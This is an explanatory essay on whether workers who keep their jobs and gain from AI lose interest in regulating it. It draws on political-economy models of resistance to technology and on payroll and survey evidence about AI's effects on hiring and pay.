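# Do workers who keep their jobs and gain from AI become less willing to regulate it?

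## What the question asks and the terms it uses

The question is whether workers who keep their jobs and gain from AI become less willing to regulate it, and whether that would weaken laws meant to keep the most advanced systems safe. Generative AI, software that produces text, code and images on request, spread through office work in the first half of the 2020s, and legislatures have since begun to write rules for it. Many voters now use AI at work, and some have lost work to it. Political scientists study how such experiences affect which rules people support.

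A hypothetical insurance office with sixty staff buys an AI system to read claims and draft replies. A year later the office has dismissed twelve clerks. Of the forty-eight people who remain, eighteen are experienced adjusters who now settle more of the difficult claims and earn 8 percent more. The other thirty earn the same as before and have a longer queue of work. The office used to hire five graduates every summer, but this summer it hired none.

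All forty-eight are retained workers, employees who keep a job in a firm or industry after it adopts AI, whether or not their pay rises. Only the eighteen adjusters have an obvious reason to dislike a law that restricts the software, and even they have seen twelve colleagues leave and may wonder how next year's version will affect them. The benefits in this office are concentrated gains, meaning higher pay, security or easier work that goes to a limited group. The adjusters resemble the people *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* (Gallego, Kurer and Schöll) calls ordinary winners of digitalisation, skilled workers who gain modestly and steadily from technology at work. Earlier research had mostly studied voters left behind by technology and entrepreneurs who grew rich from it.

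The twelve clerks are displaced workers, people who lose a job because their employer automated their tasks. They need income now, and a law on how employers may use AI would come too late to help most of them, though some would surely still want one. The five graduates are missing entrants, people (often young) whom a firm does not hire because it needs fewer staff. Nobody can say which five they are, because the insurer never advertised the jobs. A graduate with forty unanswered applications may blame AI, the economy or her degree.

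Researchers usually cannot observe which workers in an office gained from AI and which lost. Many rely instead on AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or assist. A clerk whom the office dismissed and a clerk whom it promoted to supervise the software have the same score because they have the same occupation.

### Four kinds of regulation

Someone who tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI might mean any of four different policies, and each would affect the people in the insurance office differently.

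Workplace AI rules are laws or contract clauses on how employers may use AI for tasks, monitoring, hiring or dismissal. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several on 30 September 2026. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* that they forbid employers to rely on AI to decide whom to fire or to infer a worker's emotional state from biometric data, and require written notice when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the firing rule in his bill more narrowly, as a bar on relying solely on automated systems to fire or discipline workers, with a human check where such systems assist. The insurance office could still dismiss its twelve clerks because the software does their work, as long as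 a person made the decision.

Compensation policy helps people who lose from AI, through unemployment benefits, retraining or transfers. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon introduced a bill that would let unemployment benefits run for 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26 (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A bill from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona would set up a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities and, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), make the companies that benefit most from AI invest in American workers. Neither bill would slow AI down, so an adjuster who wants to keep the software can support both.

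Politicians talk little about compensation when they discuss AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, searched about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments for passages on AI and work, and classified the responses that speakers proposed. Income support and redistribution made up 2.3 percent of those responses, training 20.6 percent, regulation and restriction 21.8 percent, and investment and help with adoption 55.2 percent. Promoting AI is the main alternative to regulating it in these debates, even if compensation includes training, as it does in the broad definition used here.

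Data-centre limits are moratoria, permits or local votes that restrict building the facilities AI runs on. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new permits in July 2026 until the state writes rules for the largest projects. Thibault (2026), in *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first*, described this as the first statewide moratorium in the country. On 3 November data centres featured in 41 ballot measures, and voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. These votes are a poor measure of opinion on AI at work, because residents complain about electricity, water, land and noise. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, described a poll in which support for statewide moratoria weakened when AI companies promised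 to pay the related electricity costs and reduce the local environmental damage. Those promises would do little to reassure voters worried mainly about their jobs.

Frontier-safety rules require developers of the most capable AI systems to test, report on or limit them. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, is an example. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to have a channel for reports of critical safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers who disclose serious risks (Governor's office, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*). The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply. The law does not place these duties on an insurer that only uses the software.

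A person can consistently back one kind of AI regulation and oppose another. An electrician who wires data centres may want them built but not want software to decide whether he keeps his job. Unions have divided along such lines. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, reported that the electrical workers' and plumbers' unions had joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight data-centre moratoria, while the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, was pressing state legislatures to limit AI surveillance of workers. If a survey's only question is whether AI needs "more regulation", its results cannot distinguish these positions.

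Preemption is when a federal law blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes one such proposal from a Democrat and a Republican in the House. A preemption clause with broad enough wording could block both a state's workplace rules and its frontier-safety rules, so people who care about only one of the two would have a stake in the other.

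### The five links

The hypothesis that satisfied retained workers will weaken AI safety law is really a chain of five claims, and it needs all of them.

1. The gains from AI at work go to retained workers, and not only to shareholders, customers or AI companies.
2. Those workers notice the gains and credit AI for them.
3. Crediting AI changes what they think about regulating it.
4. Unions, parties or lobbies carry the changed views into politics.
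5. The result affects laws on the safety of advanced AI, and not just laws about the workplace.

Later sections test these claims against the evidence. Even if all five hold, the effect on public support for regulation could be small, because each step applies to only some of the people in the step before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has improved the pay or security of 30 voters in every 100, that half of those 30 credit AI for it, and that a fifth of those 15 stop supporting regulation as a result. Support falls by three points. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin 2026) reports that 76 percent of the 2,980 Americans polled by University of Southern California researchers in October 2026 said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Losing three points would not threaten a majority of that size. The hypothesis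 matters only if the shifts are much larger than these or the people who shift have influence out of proportion to their number, so the claim about unions, parties and lobbies is more important than it first looks.

It is unclear whether workers credit AI at all. The Institute for the Future of Work's summary of *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022), a review of research on technology and voting, includes a warning that voters may misjudge the causes of economic change and blame the wrong thing. Since 2025, New York has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI played a part. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, Giella (2026) found that no notice had cited AI in the year after the change. Yet she also reports a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which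 employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. AI may have caused few layoffs in New York, or employers there may prefer not to disclose its role.

That evidence concerns workers who lose from AI, but the hypothesis is about workers who gain, and they probably have worse information about how AI affects them. An adjuster gets no notice that her raise came from the software, and she may well credit her own skill. People who were never hired because of AI get no notice either, since layoff laws cover only layoffs. However, California's new notice law, which takes effect in July 2027, also orders a state department to study how AI affects hiring.

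*What is Work For?* (2026), a survey of workers in four countries, found that those who reported more AI exposure in their own jobs had more favourable views of AI's broader impact. This could mean that exposure improves workers' views of AI, but a simpler explanation is that people who like AI use it more. People can also think AI is useful and still want strict rules for it. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) comes closer to measuring views on policy. In its survey of 11 countries, demand for strict regulation of workplace AI fell sharply when the scenario shown to respondents included new jobs as well as lost ones. However, people may respond differently to changes in jobs overall than to a raise of their own.

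The step from the workplace to safety law seems to me to be the least obvious of the five.

SB 53 does the adjuster no harm that she can see, so her raise gives her no direct reason to oppose it. Her interests could still work against such laws indirectly if she came to distrust all AI rules, if a lobby enlisted her employer's trade association against them, or if Congress preempted state workplace rules and frontier-safety rules in a single bill.

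### How researchers test claims like these

People who gain from AI differed from other people before AI arrived. They tend to have more schooling and safer jobs, and either could explain their politics. Most methods in this field are designed to separate AI's effect on politics from the effect of these earlier differences.

A natural experiment compares people who were affected by a change with people who were not, when something outside their control determined who was affected, much as a coin toss would. If an insurer installed its AI system in offices in alphabetical order of town, researchers could compare workers in Ashford, who already had it, with workers in York, who did not yet, because alphabetical order is unrelated to workers' politics. The comparison fails if the two groups of offices also differed in some other relevant way.

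An instrumental variable is an outside factor that makes people more likely to do the thing under study and affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a software supplier bundled AI with contract renewals in some offices for its own billing reasons, and AI use there was 20 percentage points higher than in other offices and support for regulation was 2 points lower. Dividing 2 by 20 gives 0.1, so using AI would lower the chance of supporting regulation by about 10 points among workers who used it because of the bundle. If the bundle also raised prices and led to pay cuts, the estimate would be wrong.

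In a panel study, researchers interview the same people repeatedly. Fixed effects are a statistical adjustment that compares each person only with herself at other times. This removes the influence of anything about her that stays constant, such as her upbringing, but not of things that change along with AI, such as a promotion in the same year. Gallego and colleagues combined panel data from the United Kingdom with data on industries.

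In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two invented options whose features vary at random. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each proposal for governing AI favoured either innovation or safety, put either governments or companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, about four times the gap on either of the other features. The method separates the effect of each feature on people's choices, but those choices have no consequences for them.

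A policy's popularity is the share of people who favour it when asked, like the 76 percent in the Californian researchers' poll. Its salience is how much it matters relative to other issues when people vote or politicians decide what to spend time on. Chueri and Törnberg found that speeches on AI and work were increasing but still made up less than 1 percent of parliamentary speech in 2026. That share measures politicians' attention, and voters' attention only indirectly. An adjuster who tells a pollster she favours AI rules but would never change her vote over them adds to the policy's popularity but gives her representative little reason to act on it.

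## Economic models of who supports restricting a technology

Economic theory describes people like the adjuster, who favours AI rules but would never change her vote over them. The American economist Mancur Olson spent much of his career studying why people with a shared interest so often do nothing about it. Olson (2008), a dictionary entry titled *collective action*, summarises the theory. A law that benefits a group benefits every member, so a worker who skips the meeting and keeps her dues gets the same law as the worker who ran the campaign. Her own contribution will almost never decide the outcome, so if she considers only her own interest, she won't contribute.

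Small groups can overcome the temptation to leave the lobbying to others. In a group of ten equal members, each gets a tenth of whatever one member's effort wins for the group, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. In a hypothetical example, defeating an AI law is worth $20 million to each of three software firms, and passing it is worth $300 to each of a million office workers. The workers have five times as much at stake in total. But a firm that spends $2 million on lobbyists and raises its chance of success by 20 percentage points gains an expected $4 million, twice what it spent, while a worker who gives $50 has no measurable effect on the outcome.

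Large groups can organise too, if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributed. Some unions make membership a condition of employment, and doctors' and lawyers' associations offer certification, referrals and insurance. Established workers can set up such incentives far more easily than anyone else. The unemployed have no shared workplace where they could meet or make membership a condition of employment. People who would gain from entering a closed profession are in much the same position.

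In the hypothetical insurance office, the eighteen adjusters share a building and perhaps a professional body. The twelve dismissed clerks have scattered, and the five graduates who would have been hired do not know who they are. Olson's theory therefore implies that legislators will hear more from retained workers than from displaced workers or missing entrants, but it does not predict which side the retained workers will take. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) lists slower adoption of new technology by society among the effects of organised coalitions implied by his 1982 book. A body of adjusters might lobby to require a qualified adjuster's signature on every claim, and against restrictions on the software its members use. Retained workers without a union or professional body would have little effect either way.

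### A vote among a hundred workers

What workers want can depend on when they vote. Suppose a hundred workers vote on a rule that blocks AI in their workplaces. If AI comes, 60 of them will gain 10 each and 40 will lose 20 each, and nobody knows who is who. The workers are risk-neutral, which means they care about the average outcome and do not mind uncertainty for its own sake. Each of them makes the same calculation:

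0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

All hundred vote for the rule, although 60 of them would have gained without it.

Now suppose a court strikes the rule down, employers adopt AI, and all the workers learn whether they gained or lost. When somebody proposes restoring the rule, the 60 who gained vote it down. They have the same values as before but new information. If the gain had been 15, the calculation would have come to +1, and all hundred would have opposed the rule from the start. Workers switch to opposing the rule when the gain exceeds about 13.3.

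The logic comes from *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991), which used it to explain why voters reject trade reforms that most of them would later like. In its example, 40 percent of people work in industries that reform would help and 60 percent in industries it would hurt, though a third of the second group would switch industries and gain. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2, so a majority benefits and the economy gains 0.04 per person. But before the reform, each worker in the threatened industries has only a one-in-three chance of gaining, so her expected loss is 0.067. These workers are the majority, so they vote the reform down.

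Authoritarian governments in Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s imposed trade reform against the wishes of business, which then became its strongest defender. The hypothesis about AI is that workers who keep their jobs will shift from opposition to support in the same way.

In the hundred-worker vote with a gain of 10, AI lowers the workers' total income by 200, unlike in the trade case. The unanimous vote to block it was good for the workers as a group, and the later majority defends a change that left them poorer overall, though customers and shareholders may have gained. So a shift in opinion after adoption doesn't prove that the early fears were mistaken.

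Voters can also pass a reform that hurts most of them. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, only 10 percent of people are sure to gain, but everyone else expects a small gain of 0.015, so the reform passes. Then 70 percent turn out to have lost, and they can repeal it. Voters don't get the same chance to correct a mistaken rejection, because nobody learns who would have gained from a reform that never happened. Fernandez and Rodrik therefore conclude that uncertainty generally favours the status quo.

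With AI, the status quo is usually adoption. Trade reform needs a law, but employers can install software without one, so votes are needed to restrict AI rather than to allow it. By the time a legislature considers a restriction, many workers know whether they have gained or lost. Lawmakers can act sooner, however, and Chueri and Törnberg stress that governments can subsidise AI or regulate its use at work before stable groups of winners and losers exist. By the arithmetic above, voting early makes a restriction more likely to pass if workers expect to lose on average, and less likely if they expect to gain.

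Support for AI may also grow after adoption because people adapt to it. A comment on the trade paper, published in the same journal and also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), points out that reform draws people into the activities it rewards. They then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known everything in advance. For example, an adjuster who has spent a year learning the software has gained a stake in it.

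The winners could afford to buy the losers' consent. With a gain of 15 each, the 60 winners collect 900 in total, enough to pay each of the 40 losers 20 and keep 100. But Fernandez and Rodrik argue that once the winners know who they are, they form a majority and can vote to stop paying. Workers who foresee this will discount the promise of payment. A union contract that shares the gains is one way to make that promise harder to break.

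### The next round

Employers rarely adopt AI once and stop, so a worker who gained from this year's software must think about next year's. Suppose that in a second round each retained worker loses 20 with probability *q* and otherwise gains another 10. Her expected change is

10 × (1 − *q*) − 20 × *q* = 10 − 30*q*

which is negative when *q* is more than 1/3. Above that point she wants the rule again, to stop the next version.

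In the first round, 40 percent of workers lost. If a retained worker expects the second round to be like the first, her *q* is 0.4 and she backs the rule, as do the other 59. She opposes it only if she thinks keeping her job shows that she is safer than the average worker was. She may well be right, since employers tend to keep people whose skills suit the software, but it may also be wishful thinking. The hypothesis about satisfied retained workers depends heavily on whether they expect the same risk as in the first round or a lower one.

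Her support also depends on what the rule covers. A freeze lets her keep the 10 she has already gained. A rule that also removed the existing software would take that 10 away, so she would back it only if *q* were above 2/3. A worker who dislikes risk would start to support either rule at a lower *q*.

Most people also learn slowly whether they have gained. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009) models a group that votes repeatedly between a safe option, which pays everyone the same, and a risky one, which is good for some members and worthless for others. Good news reaches the true winners at random times and turns them into "sure winners". Everyone else grows more pessimistic the longer they go without news. Suppose the thirty people in the insurance office whose pay has not changed each began 60 percent confident that AI would be good for them. If good news reaches true winners once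 every two years on average, two years without any should lower that confidence to about 36 percent.

A worker who does not yet know whether she will gain from an AI system has two further worries. Those who gain may become a majority and lock in a system that is bad for her, which Strulovici calls the loser trap. Or she may turn out to gain, only for workers who are still unsure to take the system away, which he calls winner frustration. Both worries make a group less willing to experiment than a single person would be. But a colleague's success makes the workers who are still unsure more willing to continue using the system, because it is then more likely to last and they may yet benefit. If this holds in offices, a few visible promotions could weaken support for restrictions among people who have gained nothing so far.

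Workers who benefit from one technology can still oppose the next if it threatens the value of their skills. In the model in *Choosing Not To Grow* (Krusell and Rios-Rull, 1992), people live for three periods, and those who spend two of them learning one technology can manage production with it in the third. Managers' pay depends on how many young workers join them. A newer technology would draw those workers away, so managers vote for a tax high enough to prevent its adoption, even though the tax raises no money. Young people and unskilled older workers tend to prefer growth, and the outcome depends on how many people already have skills to protect. The paper's real-world example is typesetting, where workers with the old skills delayed the move to computers. A later version of the model, in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's *Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth*, produces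 long cycles of stagnation and growth because each wave of innovation creates a group that resists the next.

An adjuster who is expert in the 2026 software fits this model quite well. She would defend that software and welcome obstacles to its successor, so she has a selfish reason to support limits on more capable systems. That reason is weak if a frontier-safety law requires only tests and reports, because such a law may never delay the successor.

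### Losing money and losing power

In all three voting models, people oppose a technology mainly because they expect to lose income. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that this explains much of the historical opposition that succeeded in blocking technologies. Few groups have stopped a major economic change merely because it cost them money, and the Luddites, skilled weavers whom machines had put out of work, failed. A group strong enough to block a technology should also be able to allow it and tax the proceeds. They argue that the groups that block a technology are those that have political power and expect to lose it because of the technology.

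In their model, a monopolist controls the government and must decide whether to block a rival with a better technology. In an invented example, holding office is worth 10 to the monopolist, the old business is worth 4, taxing the rival would bring in 6, and blocking costs 1. If the monopolist is certain to keep power, blocking yields 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 and admitting the rival yields 10 + 6 = 16, so the monopolist admits the rival. If admitting the rival cuts the chance of keeping power to a half, while blocking would keep power safe, admission yields only 16 ÷ 2 = 8, so the monopolist blocks.

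Acemoglu and Robinson's main illustration is railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, compared with 501 km in the Russian empire and 1,357 km in the Habsburg empire. Industrialisation threatened landowners' incomes in all four places. British and German landowners expected to keep their political power and did not resist, while the Russian and Austro-Hungarian elites feared losing theirs and did. Acemoglu and Robinson call this explanation speculative. In a later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they add that elites seldom block when they are firmly entrenched or when political competition is strong. Blocking is more likely between these extremes, when an elite has few rivals but its power is still under threat.

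It is a stretch to apply a theory of monarchs and landowners to retained workers, because they do not run governments. Their union is the nearest equivalent. When an employer replaces a third of the workforce with software, the union loses members, dues and the ability to stop work, even if everyone who remains earns more. Its leaders could therefore oppose software that most remaining members like. A union confident of keeping its bargaining role would do better to accept the software and claim a share of the savings. On this view, a union's security predicts its position better than its members' pay does.

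### Insiders and outsiders

In *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies* (2005), the political scientist David Rueda divides workers by how secure their jobs are. Insiders have highly protected jobs. Outsiders are unemployed or have badly paid jobs with few rights, and he counts students among them because they cannot be sure of finding work. Insiders want strong laws against dismissal. They are less keen on training schemes and unemployment benefits, because their taxes help pay for them and newly trained outsiders might undercut their wages. Outsiders want this spending, and they may prefer weaker dismissal laws in the hope that employers would then hire more.

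Rueda checked these assumptions against a 1996 Eurobarometer survey covering most of Western Europe. Respondents said whether they would pay more tax to create jobs, and whether the government should guarantee work or training to every school leaver. Outsiders supported both ideas far more than insiders did, and insiders answered much like managers and business owners. Rueda presents the figures as an illustration, not a systematic test.

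If retained workers behave like insiders, gaining from AI would not make them oppose regulation in general. They would support workplace AI rules that stop employers from dismissing current staff, but they would be lukewarm about compensation policy and do little for people who were never hired. A ban on AI-driven dismissals would protect the eighteen adjusters, for example, while still letting the insurer stop hiring graduates. However, retained workers may not be insiders in Rueda's sense, because Rueda's insiders feel safe and someone who has just watched twelve colleagues leave may not. Rueda accepts that insiders who might lose their jobs have some reason to back benefits. Later studies reviewed by Chueri and Törnberg find that workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation, though not necessarily training and other social investment.

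Rueda also argues that social democratic parties side with insiders, partly because outsiders participate less in politics. Buergisser and Kurer (2019) describe the research on this as unsettled. Protected industrial jobs are often in shrinking sectors, and one long-standing argument holds that left-wing parties should turn to white-collar workers instead to win votes. Office workers who keep their jobs could then gain attention from parties that once built their programmes around factory workers.

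*Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which two parties compete for votes by promising how far to limit automation and how to share the money it saves. When automation saves a lot, the winning party promises to allow as much of it as possible, which puts every worker's job at risk, and to divide the whole surplus among the working population. Most workers then expect to earn more than before. When automation saves little, the winning party promises to restrict it enough to protect high-skilled workers, including the worker of median skill, and to pay nothing to the less skilled workers who remain exposed.

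Retained workers therefore benefit from regulation where AI is mediocre and have reason to stop supporting it where AI is very productive, much as the hundred voters changed sides when the gain rose from 10 to 15. The generous outcome depends on parties keeping a promise to share that Fernandez and Rodrik distrust. ResponseSource's *Governments may approve AI taking human jobs where profits soar*, a press release about the study, reports that the researchers want governments to consider robot taxes, better benefits or help for workers who must change jobs.

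### Why a worker who gains may still want rules

A worker who keeps her job can use regulation to protect what she gains from AI. Suppose a claims adjuster has received an 8 percent raise because of AI, and an online insurer then starts settling claims with no staff at half the price. Her employer may lose customers, which would put her raise at risk. A law requiring human review of every claim would hurt the online insurer far more than her employer, so she could use AI all day and still campaign for the law. Economists call income that depends on protection from competition a rent. Professional bodies have the organisation, in Olson's terms, to defend such income.

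A worker who gains from AI may also want a limit on every firm that she would refuse for her own. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), a firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings, but its rivals bear most of the resulting fall in consumer spending. In an invented example, each of five firms can save 10 by dismissing staff, and each firm's dismissals cut the five firms' combined sales income by 15, spread evenly. A firm acting alone saves 10 and loses 3. When all five act, each saves 10 and loses 15. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that firms can foresee this outcome and still be unable to stop. An employee whose pay follows her firm's sales would therefore have reason to prefer a law to a promise from her employer.

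A worker's savings may matter as much as her salary in determining whether she supports restricting automation. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, derive the amount of automation a household prefers from its mix of wages and capital income. In their model, when wealth is more concentrated than earnings, one person, one vote leads to less automation than the market would produce. Two workers with the same raise could therefore vote differently if one has a large pension fund invested in shares.

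Some harms of AI do not depend on pay. Software may monitor the adjuster's typing or mark her down for a slow week, and an accident with a very capable system could hurt her as badly as anyone else. Most of these models measure gains and losses in income, so they leave out such harms.

She may also care about other people. Political scientists call a preference sociotropic when it rests on how a country or group is doing rather than on the voter's own finances. If she is one of the 60 winners in the earlier vote with a gain of 10, the other 59 winners gain 590 in all and the 40 losers lose 800, so her 99 colleagues are 210 worse off together. Because so many people are affected, very little altruism is enough for her to vote to restore the rule against her own interest. She only has to value a dollar for a colleague at more than about five cents for herself.

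Altruism can also lead a worker to oppose regulation. With a gain of 15, her colleagues are better off by 85 in total, so if she adds up everyone's money she has one more reason to oppose the rule. She would support it only if she gave extra weight to the people who lost. Survey experiments offer the most direct evidence on how strong such concern is, because they can vary a respondent's own prospects separately from other people's.

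| Motive | What a retained worker who has gained wants | Effect on her support for frontier-safety rules | Evidence that would favour this explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | No rule that would undo her gain | None, unless she expects the rules to cost her something | Support for workplace AI rules falls among workers who got a raise, but not among colleagues who only kept their jobs |
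| Fear of being next | Current software, and a limit on the next version once *q* exceeds 1/3 | A rise, if she thinks the rules will slow more capable systems | Support follows expected job loss more closely than past pay |
| Protection of rents | Rules that shield current staff or keep out competitors | Little or none | Support depends on whom the rule protects |
| Concern for others | Rules wherever she thinks AI harms people overall | A rise, if she thinks many people are in danger | Support follows her view of harm to others and barely changes with her own pay |

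## Payroll and job data on who gains and loses from workplace AI

In the hypothetical insurance office, eighteen adjusters got an 8 percent raise because of AI, while twelve clerks and five graduates lost their jobs. Economists who have looked for the same pattern in real employment records have found signs of fewer jobs for graduates, but few dismissed clerks and hardly any raises.

### Young people whom firms did not hire

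The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the full-time staff of a fixed set of ADP's client firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In data to July 2025, this gap was 15 percent.

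Among experienced workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs grew about 10 percent, roughly in line with other jobs. Total employment at these firms rose about 6 percent, and about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job losses.

Since 2022, departures, including both dismissals and resignations, have fallen across age groups. Among young workers, they fell at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in jobs with little exposure. Most of the 19 percent gap between the two therefore comes from weaker hiring into highly exposed jobs.

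Changes in employment also varied with how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. Employment fell for young workers in occupations where people mostly ask AI to do the task. Where people mostly ask for help, employment was flat or rising, and it rose slightly more for workers over 40. That small rise is the closest thing to a gain for experienced staff in the payroll data, and it is in the number employed, not in pay.

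The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already falling back before ChatGPT existed, but by late 2022 they had returned to their earlier relative position, and they kept falling after that. The effect of education is harder to separate from that of AI, because exposed jobs usually need a degree and the least exposed jobs rarely do. When the researchers compared the most and least exposed occupations directly, the young workers' shortfall was 18 percent, and adjusting for the share of graduates cut it to 9 percent. The 9 percent figure is better if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling, hurt young graduates, while the 18 percent figure is better if AI hurts graduates because it is good at what colleges teach.

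The national gap between the most and least exposed young workers may well be smaller than 19 percent. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 percent in ADP's data but 2 percent in the American Community Survey, a government household survey, and the survey figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and tracking a fixed set of firms leaves out start-ups.

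Danish data allow a more direct test because they show which workplaces adopted AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in 11 highly exposed occupations such as accounting, customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official records of earnings, hours and jobs. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark as well. But workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not cut junior jobs more than others, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even modest differences.

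The simplest explanation is that something other than AI has been keeping young Danes out of these jobs. But comparing firms that adopted chatbots with firms that didn't cannot detect an effect on both, such as firms without chatbots holding off hiring because they expect to need fewer people soon. The Danish records also end in December 2024, and the American gap has widened since then.

By contrast, a 2025 study of American firms by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, based on résumés and job advertisements, found that fewer people were entering junior roles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite this result as broadly consistent with their own. The study treated firms as AI adopters if they advertised for generative-AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such advertisements capture the use of ordinary chatbots, which need no specialist. Firms that recruit AI specialists may also differ from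 their competitors in other ways that affect how many juniors they hire.

### Pay for the people who stayed

In the ADP data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted base pay for workers who stayed with the same employer grew slightly less in occupations more exposed to AI. The difference was not specific to young workers. This is the opposite of what would be expected if AI were making retained workers richer. Among older workers who had just changed employer, however, starting pay rose modestly faster in exposed jobs.

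Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the well-paid occupations most exposed to AI. Suppose an adjuster's salary rises from $60,000 to $61,200 and her bonus from $6,000 to $10,000. Her income rises by about 8 percent, but the payroll study would record only the 2 percent rise in her base pay.

The Danish earnings data show no average gain either. Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release and found average effects on earnings and hours close to zero. They ruled out an average effect larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said the tools made them much more productive.

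Danes who used chatbots were, however, more likely to have changed occupation, often moving into IT support or office work. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Some of that difference would probably have appeared without AI, since people tend to change occupation when it raises their pay. In both the Danish records and the ADP data, the few visible raises went to people who moved. This fits poorly with the hypothesis, which depends on a large group of people having something to protect in their old jobs.

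In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They reported that real wage growth fell 6.7 percent after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, with no detectable change in employment. It fell 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter and did not change significantly for top earners. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, suggest that employers are keeping the gains from AI by holding wages down.

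Edlich and Slok measure exposure using Claude's usage records. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, argue that such measures are probably inaccurate, and cite Edlich and Slok's paper as an example. Software that classifies chats has the text but usually not the user's occupation, so it assigns too many chats to generic tasks. In one data set, it labelled more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations as editing documents, a task found in the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers. The wage result needs to be confirmed with a better measure.

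### Winners and losers in the same job

An average of zero could mean that AI changed nobody's pay, or that some people's gains cancelled out other people's losses. Freund and Mann (2025) model how the second could happen in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*. In their model, each occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a worker has to do all of them, including those she is bad at. When software takes over one task, she spends the freed time on the rest, and her pay then depends on how good she is at those.

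In a simplified example with invented numbers, adjusters spend half their time reading files and half dealing with people, and each earns the average of her scores on the two skills. AI then takes over the reading.

| Worker | Skill at reading files | Skill with people | Pay as an adjuster before AI | Pay as an adjuster after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 14 | 10 | 14 |
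| Carla | 2 | 14 | 8 | 14 |

Carla was not an adjuster before, because she could earn 9 elsewhere, but now she becomes one. Ana leaves for a job that pays 8, losing a fifth of her income. The average pay of adjusters has risen from 10 to 14, so anyone looking only at the occupation would miss Ana's loss and conclude that AI was good for adjusters.

The full version of Freund and Mann's model groups about 19,000 tasks into 38 categories and estimates people's skills from an American survey that has tracked the same people since 1979. It projects the same three outcomes for highly exposed office jobs: people who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, those who are good with customers or at coordination stay and gain, and newcomers like Carla, whom the paperwork used to keep out, gain the most. The model holds the price of each occupation's output fixed, so it leaves out what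 would happen to Ben if cheaper claims handling pushed down the price of an adjuster's work. The Danish office workers who changed occupation and earned more look rather like Carla, but nobody has yet identified workers like Ana and Ben in payroll records.

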